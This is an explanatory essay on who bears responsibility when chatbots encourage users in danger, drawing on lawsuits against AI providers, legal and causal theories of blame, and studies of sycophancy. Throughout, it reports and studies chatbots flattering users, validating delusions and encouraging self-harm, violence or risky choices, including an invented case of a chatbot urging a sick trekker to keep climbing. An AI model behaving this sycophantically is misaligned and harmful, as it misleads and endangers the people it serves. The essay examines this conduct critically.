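# Who is responsible when a chatbot encourages a user in danger: users, AI providers and human reviewers

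## Who is involved, and what does it mean to be responsible?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them for many purposes, from getting help with homework to discussing suicidal thoughts. Some users have died, and some have killed others, after conversations with chatbots that bereaved families and survivors say encouraged them. In at least one of these cases, the chatbot's company had reviewed the user's account months earlier and decided not to call the police. Philosophers and, increasingly, judges must consider who is responsible for such harm and who should pay for it.

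The *user* is the person talking to the chatbot, who may be harmed, harm someone else, or both. The *provider* is the company that builds the chatbot or offers it to the public. Sometimes these are two companies, and one runs the other's model under its own brand. A *human reviewer* works for the provider, reads conversations that an automated filter has flagged as dangerous, and decides or recommends what to do about them.

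Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. People present at a Canadian school shooting filed 30 more on September 2, 2026, according to the same article. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list another four by individuals who say ChatGPT harmed them and eight by US states, all from one day in October. That brings the total to more than 70, compared with the 13 product liability suits in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tort case tracker* in November 2025.

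### The path of a dangerous conversation

A ChatGPT conversation is the easiest to follow from start to finish, because most of these cases involve ChatGPT and OpenAI has described its procedure in some detail.

When a user in danger first messages a chatbot, nobody at OpenAI knows about it yet. At that point, the people best placed to change the outcome are the user and anyone nearby, such as a parent, a flatmate or a doctor they are due to see soon. A teenager's parents can also link their account to the teenager's and change its settings, though they cannot read the conversations.

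When the model answers, no employee takes part in the exchange. The provider's influence came earlier, through the people who trained the model, tested it and decided that it was ready for release. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, and to point users in distress toward crisis lines, professionals and people they trust. That training can fail. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short conversations than in long or repeated ones. This is a problem because conversations about a crisis are seldom short. The company has since given the model "safety summaries", which supply context about earlier signs of danger. In its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, OpenAI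 found that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

One possible reason a model would encourage someone to do something dangerous is sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and praise the user regardless of merit. The eight states suing OpenAI allege that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and helped plan attacks. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built strong age-specific protections and that "no system can be perfect".

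Automated filters scan the conversation as it happens. They include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), blocklists and more capable reasoning models. Users and outsiders can also report content, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*. If a filter classifies a conversation as dangerous, it attaches a mark, or *flag*. Filters find only what their makers built them to find. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators in ChatGPT's earlier days were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so a user in despair could write for weeks without the conversation ever reaching a human reader.

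A flagged exchange now goes to a human reviewer, who also sees the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behavior over time. The reviewer has roughly three options: find that the user broke the rules or may commit violence, pass the case up for closer study, or dismiss it as low risk. Passing a case to someone senior or outside the company is called *escalation*. (Safety review is separate from the work described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), where people read users' prompts to improve the models.) How much attention a flagged conversation gets depends on how many reviewers there are, and there seem to be few. OpenAI referred to "a small team" in 2025, as quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny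 group that cannot keep up.

OpenAI's next step depends heavily on who is in danger. If a user seems to threaten other people, OpenAI can close the account, look for the user's other accounts and, if it sees an imminent and credible risk, notify the police. For users who might harm themselves, its 2025 policy was to offer sympathy and a hotline number without automatically referring them to the police, out of respect for their privacy. OpenAI may now notify parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a scheme that lets adults name a friend or relative in advance. ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify this person, and a small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The contact receives only a general message that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in, without any of the conversation.

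From here on, the outcome depends on people who never saw the chat. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, describes a 2026 case in Florida. In March, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and he went on to threaten to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff, whose officers checked that the woman was safe and arrested the man. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years of probation.

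The sheriff's file held only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the lawyer for a Brazilian farmer arrested after a similar tip complains of the same omission. Someone reading only the user's messages can form a view of what the user intended but can't judge what the chatbot contributed, which matters for any later argument about shares of blame. Rijo also notes that OpenAI published its figure of 200 referrals without an earlier quarter for comparison or the number of conversations behind it. Other providers disclose less. Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within six weeks in late 2026 and has published no threshold for either decision, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Authorities can also request user data. Under a policy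 in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2026) hands it over in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone's life or physical safety is in danger.

In June 2025, OpenAI's filters flagged the account of an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for what one lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and the user opened a second one. In February 2026, according to the authorities, she killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students, a teacher and herself at a school. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only afterwards. The survivors and families allege that OpenAI's investigators had recommended alerting the Canadian police, and that the department in charge of public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer told Bond that neither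 the executive whom the plaintiffs blame nor public relations had any part in the decision.

None of the people shot at that school had agreed to OpenAI's terms of use or switched on a safety setting, and none could have closed the conversation. The same is true of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in 2025. According to Cohen Milstein's *AI Injury*, her estate's suit alleges that ChatGPT validated and amplified his paranoid delusions. A single conversation can also endanger both the user and strangers. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that a father suing Google alleges Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life.

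### Four senses of "responsible"

When people are asked who was responsible for any of these deaths, they will answer different questions, because "responsible" can mean at least four things.

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one was at fault. Suppose a child darts out from behind a parked van and a careful driver cannot stop in time. The driver is causally responsible for the child's injury but is not to blame for it.

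*Moral responsibility* means being open to blame or praise for an outcome. A passer-by who sees a toddler wandering toward a pond and goes back to a phone call deserves blame for what happens next, even though in many places the law would not require them to act.

*Legal responsibility*, or liability, is an obligation to compensate someone or to undergo punishment. A party can be liable even if it did nothing wrong. For example, when a delivery driver carelessly dents a parked car on the job, the employer generally has to pay for the damage, even if it chose and trained the driver well.

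Responsibility can also mean having a task to do from now on. A lifeguard starting a shift is responsible for the swimmers, even though nothing has gone wrong yet that anyone could be blamed for.

Moral responsibility, legal liability and responsibility for particular tasks are often separate in the chatbot cases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police, which sounds like an acceptance of some moral responsibility. The company disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it reached that decision, and liability is for the courts to settle. It has also taken on new tasks, including a public safety report every six months from early 2027. "The user made the decision" and "the company knew" can both be true, and neither is enough to determine who has to pay.

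The chatbot itself can be a cause of harm. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever deserve blame, but a court cannot make a chatbot pay damages, so plaintiffs sue the companies and people behind it.

### The parts of a negligence claim

Many of the suits rest at least partly on negligence, which in law means carelessness that injures someone. The injured person, or the family after a death, must prove all four elements of the claim. First, the defendant must have had a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions for someone else's safety. Second, there must be a *breach*, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same position. The third element is *causation*. Ordinarily the breach must be a but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. The link between breach and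 harm must also be close enough to count in law, and it may not be if there was a superseding cause, a later event, often somebody's free choice, that the law treats as ending the earlier party's liability. Fourth, there must be *damage*, an actual loss of a kind that the law compensates, so a narrow escape usually does not qualify. In the suits over chatbots and violence, damage is seldom in doubt. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that the outcome of the negligence claims will depend on causation and on the particular facts of each case.

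### The trekker, an invented case

Real cases arrive with disputed facts and missing transcripts. The following one is invented, so its facts can simply be stipulated.

A woman is trekking alone toward a high mountain pass. On the first afternoon, she has a headache, feels sick and cannot eat. These are typical signs of altitude sickness, which can kill a person who keeps climbing. The standard advice is to go no higher, and to go down if the symptoms get worse. She asks a chatbot whether she should carry on. It answers that most trekkers feel like this, that she is obviously fit and determined, and that the view from the pass will be worth it. That evening she writes that she is unsteady on her feet, and the chatbot praises her for pushing through.

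The provider's filter flags the conversation. That night a human reviewer reads it and does nothing, so the user gets no warning and nobody else hears of it. In the morning the user asks the chatbot again and gets the same encouragement. She climbs, and dies before dark.

She could have turned back at any point, and another guest in the lodge might have persuaded her to. The provider could have trained the model to tell her to go down, and the reviewer could have passed the case on. We would need a model of her choices to judge whether any of this would have saved her. What her family could recover in damages is a separate question.

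Under a procedure like the one OpenAI published in April 2026, the reviewer mainly checks whether the user has broken the rules and whether she may commit violence. Neither applies to a sick woman on a mountain. She has not spoken of harming herself either, so a friend named in advance would not be alerted. The reviewer's instructions may have called for closing the file. If so, whoever wrote them bears some of the blame that seems to belong to the reviewer.

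In a variant of the story, she has booked her route through a trek operator and carries its printed schedule, in which the operator puts the pass on the second day and urges guests not to fall behind. As before, she falls ill and asks the chatbot, which tells her she should go on, and she does. But now two companies, neither aware of the other, have encouraged her to climb, and either encouragement might have been enough on its own.

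## Would the harm have happened without the chatbot?

Before the trekker died, she decided to climb, a chatbot encouraged her, and a reviewer who had read the conversation did nothing. To find out which of these caused her death, a lawyer would usually start with the *but-for test*, under which something counts as a cause if she would not have died without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury suits. The test is appealing because it picks out the people whose conduct made a difference.

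Applying the test requires choosing what to imagine in place of the act. "Without the chatbot" could mean that the trekker had no phone and asked the guest in the next bunk, that the chatbot told her to go down, or that it declined to answer. She might survive in one of these cases and die in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes how lawyers can narrow the question, using the case of a speeding train hit by a falling tree. The tree would have missed the train if it had been going slower, or even faster. The accident therefore depended on the train's exact speed, but arguably not on the fact that it was speeding, which was the careless part. In the trekker's case the careless part is the encouragement, so the right comparison is with a chatbot that told her to go no higher, rather than with a world without chatbots.

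The test also counts too many things as causes. The trekker would be alive without the mountain, her boots or the flight that brought her there. Courts narrow such a list with further rules, including the one under which a person's free choice can count as a superseding cause.

### Two causes that are each enough

A more awkward problem is that the test sometimes excludes real causes. Suppose two people each carelessly start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either one would have destroyed alone. Because the house would still have burned if one of the fires had never started, neither fire counts as a cause under the but-for test, and the owner has nobody to sue. Courts have found this absurd and hold both people liable.

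The trekker who also carries an operator's schedule is in the same position as the house. If either the schedule or the chatbot's encouragement alone would have been enough to make her go up, the provider can say that its chatbot made no difference, and the operator can say the same of its schedule.

The best-known fix is the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal scholars Hart and Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright worked it out in detail. Under this test, a condition was a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that really held and were together enough for the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The trekker's wish to reach the pass, the chatbot's encouragement and the absence of anyone to stop her were together enough for her death. Without the encouragement, the other two would not have been enough, so the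 encouragement was a cause. The schedule does not change this result, because the set need not include everything that was true that morning. The schedule was a cause as well, because it belongs to a second set in which it replaces the encouragement.

The NESS test has trouble with cases where one cause produces the harm before another can. If one fire burns down a house at noon and a second fire arrives at one o'clock, only the first destroyed the house. Defenders of the test reply that the second fire never belonged to a sufficient set, because there was no house left to burn when it arrived. Halpern objects to this kind of reply because Wright never defined "sufficient". Once the second fire is on its way, the house is certain to be gone by evening, whichever fire arrives first, so in an ordinary sense the second fire is sufficient too. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*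 (2020) tries to supply the missing definition using structural equations, the tool Halpern prefers.

### A causal model of the trekker

A *structural causal model* is a list of things that could have gone differently, with a rule for how each depends on the others. To ask what would have happened, you change one item by hand, leave the other rules alone and work out the result. The trekker's story needs seven items, each of which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not:

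- W: she wishes to reach the pass
- E: the chatbot encourages her
- F: the filter flags the conversation
- R: the reviewer acts on a flag
- C: she continues
- I: someone intervenes
- H: she comes to harm

Three rules connect them. She continues if she wishes to and the chatbot encourages her. Someone intervenes if there is a flag and the reviewer acts. Harm occurs if she continues and nobody intervenes. Since the smaller of two such numbers is 1 only when both are 1, the rules can be written as:

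- C = min(W, E)
- I = min(F, R)
- H = min(C, 1 − I)

In the story, W, E and F are 1 and R is 0, so C is 1, I is 0 and H is 1, meaning she dies. We can test the causes by changing one value at a time. If either she has no wish to reach the pass or the chatbot does not encourage her, C becomes 0 and she lives. If the reviewer acts, I becomes 1 and H becomes 0, so she also lives. Her wish, the encouragement and the reviewer's inaction are therefore each but-for causes of her death, and none of them excludes the others.

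Removing the flag does not save her, so raising it did not cause her death. But the reviewer's inaction made a difference only because the flag was raised. Without it, I would equal 0 whatever the value of R. The model can also include the provider's earlier choices. If better training would have replaced the encouragement with advice to go down, the poor training is also a but-for cause.

In the variant, S stands for the operator's schedule, and the trekker continues if she wishes to and has the chatbot's encouragement, the schedule, or both: C = min(W, max(E, S)). Setting E or S alone to 0 now changes nothing. The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with this by asking whether the harm depends on the act *under some contingency*, meaning after a change to one or more of the other facts. Without the schedule, the trekker would have climbed if the chatbot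 encouraged her and turned back if it didn't, so the encouragement is a cause. The same reasoning, with the chatbot silent, makes the schedule a cause.

They have to limit the contingencies, because otherwise fires that arrive too late would also count as causes. Their definition has three conditions. First, the act and the harm must both have happened. Second, the harm must depend on the act under some contingency, and under that contingency the act must still bring about the harm when any of the steps in between are reset to what they actually were. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "she was encouraged and she sneezed" does not count as a cause.

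The second condition is the most important, and Halpern explains it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock smashes it, and Billy's perfectly aimed rock passes through the space where it had been. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have smashed the bottle. But his rock did not actually hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed, his throw would not break the bottle even without Suzy's, so it is not a cause. To get this result, the causal model must include whether Billy's rock hit. The trekker's model might likewise need to include whether she ever read the schedule. Perhaps it stayed folded in her rucksack, and she would have looked at it only if the chatbot had not answered. In that case the chatbot's encouragement was a cause of her death, and the schedule was not.

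### Degrees of responsibility

So far, something either is a cause or is not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern also give each cause a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the act. Anything that was not a cause gets 0. In their example, eleven people vote in an election. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, the outcome depends on each vote for the winner, so k is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch before the outcome depended on any one vote, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

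In the trekker's original story, her wish, the chatbot's encouragement and the reviewer's inaction each make a difference to whether the harm happens, even if nothing else changes. In the variant, the chatbot makes a difference only if the schedule also changes, and vice versa.

| | Chatbot only | Chatbot and schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Her wish to reach the pass | 1 | 1 |
| The chatbot's encouragement | 1 | 1/2 |
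| The operator's schedule | – | 1/2 |
| The reviewer's inaction | 1 | 1 |

Each column adds up to three because the numbers are not shares of one total. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) contrasts them with a measure that does compare the parties in one situation with each other.

The number also doesn't measure how strong an influence was. One line in a printed schedule and a long evening of flattery get 1/2 each if either would have been enough. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly a naive" one and considers alternatives, such as giving some items more weight than others, but somebody would have to choose the weights. The result can also change with the model. In Chockler and Halpern's paper, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in a simple model and 1 in a more detailed one. It drops back to 1/2 if the modeler excludes a case in which Billy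 throws and misses.

The model's assumption that the trekker continues only if someone encourages her matters far more than any of this. If she was so set on the pass that she would have gone anyway, the rule becomes C = W, and the chatbot's degree drops from 1 to 0. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a strength, because the argument should be about whose model fits the world better. That seems fair, but it also means that the mathematics cannot settle whether she would have gone anyway, which is the point on which a provider and a bereaved family are most likely to disagree.

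### Why the reviewer's silence counts and a stranger's does not

Like almost everyone else, the reviewer did nothing. The guest in the next bunk, for example, could have talked the trekker out of climbing but said nothing. If the model includes the guest's silence, that silence is a but-for cause with degree 1, just as the reviewer's inaction is.

Halpern discusses the same puzzle in a hospital with 100 doctors. One of them is assigned to a patient and forgets to give him his medicine, and he stays ill. Any of the other 99 could have treated him. A good way to avoid counting them as causes is to rank situations by how normal they are and consider only contingencies at least as normal as what really happened. This is better than simply leaving those doctors out of the model, which hides the choice to exclude them. Doctors normally treat only the patients assigned to them, so only the assigned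 doctor's omission counts as a cause. In the same way, a reviewer's job is to act on dangerous conversations, while nobody expects hotel guests to examine each other for altitude sickness.

"Normal" here covers both what people usually do and what they ought to do. In *Cause by Omission and Norm*, Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) argue, with experimental evidence, that such norms explain why we pick out one omission among many. In a survey for mock jurors, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) treats separately whether someone contributed to a harm, whether they should have prevented it and whether they could have. The guest could have prevented the trekker's death but had no particular obligation to.

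The law makes a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American courts usually impose no liability for failing to prevent a harm, even when acting would have prevented it. The exceptions are for people with a special status, such as parents, people who have undertaken to help, and people who caused the danger. A provider that has set up a team to read flagged conversations, and whose product has been encouraging the user, seems closer to the last two exceptions than a passing stranger does. Whether a court would agree depends on what duty the provider owes the user, which a causal model cannot determine.

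One problem with bringing norms into causation is that somebody has to choose the norms. Halpern admits that a modeler could make almost any causal claim false by choosing which situations to rank as more normal. In his example, a seat belt breaks in a crash. The belt can count as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the law requires, but if it met the standard, people blame the force of the crash. Similarly, if the reviewer's instructions called for closing the trekker's file, then closing it was the normal thing to do. A provider should not be able to shrink its causal role by writing undemanding rules for its staff, so the standard has to come from outside the company.

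If the filter missed the trekker's conversation and the reviewer would have dismissed it anyway, repairing either safeguard alone would not have saved her, so each failure has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Courts hold both fire-starters liable in the two-fires case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they mostly hold nobody liable for two omissions that were each enough to cause the harm. This could matter where one company runs the filter and another employs the reviewers, since each could point to the other's failure. If one provider runs both, a court could ask whether a working system would have saved her.

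Stopping someone else from helping is different from failing to help. If a person holds back a lifeguard and a swimmer drowns, courts often treat that person as a cause of the drowning. Philosophers call this *double prevention*, and *Absence and Abnormality* argues that it is a problem for accounts of causation that rely on what is normal. The Tumbler Ridge families allege something similar, that another department overruled OpenAI's investigators, which the company denies. Even if the allegation were true, OpenAI could argue that a company that rejects its own employees' proposal has only declined to help, since courts treat some double preventions as mere omissions.

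### What each party could be expected to know

The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*. To calculate it, they multiply the degree of responsibility in each situation the person thought possible by how likely the person thought that situation was, then add up the results. Suppose the reviewer thought there was a one in ten chance that the trekker would keep climbing without a warning but stop if warned. The reviewer's inaction has a degree of responsibility of 1 in that situation and 0 in all others, so the degree of blame is 0.1. But perhaps a reviewer with basic training in medical emergencies would have put the chance at six in ten. Based on what the reviewer *should* have believed, the degree of blame is then 0.6. In a similar example from Chockler and Halpern, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing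 its side effects, and the patient's lawyer tries to persuade the court that the doctor should have known about them.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, build such expectations into a framework for people and AI systems that work together. In their setting, the AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a human. They first measure the blame for the arrangement as a whole by how much it increases the probability of a bad outcome compared with leaving every decision to the human. They can reduce this blame to account for the money or time the AI saves.

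They then sort individual errors by whether the human working alone would have made the same mistake. If not, the error was *avoidable*, and the AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible. If so, the error was *inevitable*, and the human is responsible if the AI flagged it. If the AI did not flag it, the AI and the designers are responsible, even though a flag would have changed nothing. They reason that a responsible AI system should consider asking for help when it might be wrong, whether or not help would have worked in that case.

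One of their tests used 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A weak neural network read each image and passed the uncertain ones to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the stronger network alone reached 0.896 and the combination reached 0.831. Of the combined system's 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The framework holds the "doctor" responsible only for the last 2. It departs far from the but-for test, because more than half of the errors it assigns to the AI and its designers would have happened anyway.

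The test provides little evidence about real reviewers because no human took part, and a network does not get tired or follow a manager's instructions. Qi and colleagues also leave sequences of decisions for later work, but a chat is a long sequence in which each reply affects the next message.

The trekker's case is also difficult because responsibility depends on which decision we examine. If it is whether to intervene, responsibility falls on the reviewer, who failed after the filter flagged the case. If it is what to tell a woman with a headache on a mountain, the error was avoidable, because a competent human would have told her not to climb. Responsibility then falls on the AI and the people who designed the flagging. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither accounts for the trekker's own choice.

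### What a chat log can prove

The trekker's model gives definite answers because its rules are assumed. In a real case the family has to prove them, which in a civil suit usually means showing that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that causation is hard to establish in such cases and mentions the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who took his own life in April 2025.

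The parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege in their lawsuit that ChatGPT engaged in harmful conversation with him for months (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). OpenAI answered that his full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back to several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder reports that OpenAI also says the plaintiffs quoted only selected chats, and that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

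A chat log is good evidence of what the user and the chatbot said, and in what order. It can show whether the chatbot discouraged the user from talking to a relative, and whether a warning came before or after the encouragement. The most useful passages may be those where the user wavers. If the user writes that they have decided to stop, the chatbot argues against it, and the user then returns to the plan, that is better evidence of influence than any count of good or bad replies.

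The 100 referrals are relevant to how carefully the chatbot behaved, but they do not show that its other messages had no effect. A long history of suicidal thoughts also does not rule out the chatbot as a cause. Such a history makes it more likely that the death would have happened anyway, but it could also make a person vulnerable to encouragement. In the trekker's model, her wish to reach the pass came first, and the encouragement was still a but-for cause. The law has long held that a wrongdoer must take the victim as he finds him, so a pre-existing condition is not in itself a defense.

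Parts of a chat log are only the user's account of events outside the chat. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that Raine told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The log can show that he wrote this, but not what those people noticed or what they would have done if someone had alerted them.

An engineer can give the model the same messages again and see how else it might have replied, but nobody can test what the user would have done after a different reply. This problem is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawsuit over a sailor who fell from a tug that had no life preserver to throw him. Whether one would have saved him depended on whether anyone would have thought of using it, thrown it in time and got it close enough for him to reach. It is even harder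 to say whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting at Tumbler Ridge. About eight months passed between OpenAI's closing the first account and the shooting, and the answer depends on what officers would have found and done in that time.

For the reviewer to save the trekker, a message had to reach the lodge, someone had to wake her, she had to listen and she had to get down in time. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the one before it had worked, the chance of saving her was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That is less than even, so her family would fail to prove that the reviewer's inaction was a but-for cause, although acting was plainly worthwhile. Some courts instead ask about a *lost chance*, meaning whether the harm would have been less likely without the act or omission. On that approach, the family could argue that she lost a 41% chance of survival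 because the reviewer stayed silent. To make the same argument about the chatbot's encouragement, they would need studies of many users showing how often people in her position turn back when a chatbot tells them to.

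## Does a chatbot's encouragement change what people do?

A study of how often trekkers turn back when a chatbot tells them to would be evidence about *general causation*, or whether a kind of exposure can raise the risk of a kind of harm. *Specific causation* is whether the exposure harmed a particular person. Smoking can cause lung cancer, for example, without having caused a particular smoker's cancer. A family suing over a death has to prove specific causation, which will be hard if a chatbot's encouragement never changes what anyone does.

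The best way to test whether a chatbot's encouragement changes what people do is a randomized experiment. Researchers would recruit many trekkers with early altitude sickness, have a chatbot encourage a random half to keep climbing and tell the rest to go down, and count how many in each group climbed and how many died. Because the groups were chosen at random, any difference too large to be luck would be due to the chatbot. No ethics board would approve this, so researchers run experiments on decisions where less is at stake.

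Even the forbidden experiment would not settle whether encouragement caused a particular trekker to climb. Suppose 60 of 100 encouraged trekkers climb, compared with 40 of 100 who are told to go down. Encouragement increases the number who climb, but about 40 of the 60 would have climbed anyway, assuming nobody climbs just to defy the chatbot. The chance that encouragement was decisive for any one of the 60 is therefore about 20 in 60, or a third, which falls short of "more likely than not". That chance exceeds one half only if encouragement more than doubles the number who climb. Still, a particular trekker's chat log could show that she was easier to sway than most.

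### Judgments and decisions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The forum's readers had judged that all of the writers were in the wrong, but the models endorsed what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed harmful conduct 47% of the time in a set of statements, including some about deception and self-harm.

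The models are no longer current, so the experiments on people matter more here. In one by Cheng and colleagues, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. On seven-point scales, the people whose conduct was endorsed felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people only imagined being in a conflict. (A 2025 preprint with the same title reported two of the three experiments.) When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Writing an apology for a study is closer to real behavior than rating oneself on a scale, but it is not the same as apologizing.

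Because the second chatbot criticized people, we cannot tell whether praise made them more stubborn or criticism made them humbler. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other party more. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, are closer to the trekker's case, which depends on the difference between encouragement and a warning.

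In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary). Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but did not leave people significantly further apart than those who had decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would drive people apart.

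Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the accompanying facts. Their results are good evidence against the idea that a flattering chatbot generally pushes people to extremes. They are less reassuring about people in danger, because none of the decisions involved a risk to anyone's life, and the trekker's chatbot gave her no facts against climbing. An average can also hide a small group whom the chatbot pushes further, and the people in the lawsuits are a tiny fraction of all users.

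### How a false belief can grow

People who allow for a chatbot's flattery can still be misled if they underestimate it. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his neighbors are spying on him. He assumes that a chatbot would agree with him 90% of the time if this were true and 30% of the time if it were false. If he treats each agreement as new evidence, each one triples the odds, and five raise his estimate from 1% to about 71%. But if the chatbot agrees with everybody, its agreement is not evidence, and his estimate should have stayed at 1%.

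*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a similar feedback loop. In the simulations, even an ideal Bayesian, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, is at risk of becoming confident in something outlandish. In an online experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a rule with a popular chatbot's help. The chatbot's default behavior made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that an ordinary chatbot made answers slightly more accurate when a question had a correct answer. Perhaps their chatbot more often had something useful to add besides agreement.

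For delusions outside the laboratory, the evidence comes from chat logs. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. One of them died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. (For how often it encouraged violence, the paper gives both 17% and 33.3%.)

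These logs show that chatbots do give the kind of encouragement alleged in the lawsuits. They cannot show how common it is, because many of the users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and there was no comparison group. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses such logs to examine who influenced whom. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the messages better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. This is some evidence that the chatbots did more than echo beliefs their users already held, although a worsening illness might produce a similar pattern.

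### Weeks and months of use

The conversations in the lawsuits often went on for months, much longer than most experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Their preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot's was also 0.37 points weaker. They spent no less time with other people. These effects are small, but they suggest that flattery can make a chatbot more appealing relative to the people who might talk a user out of something.

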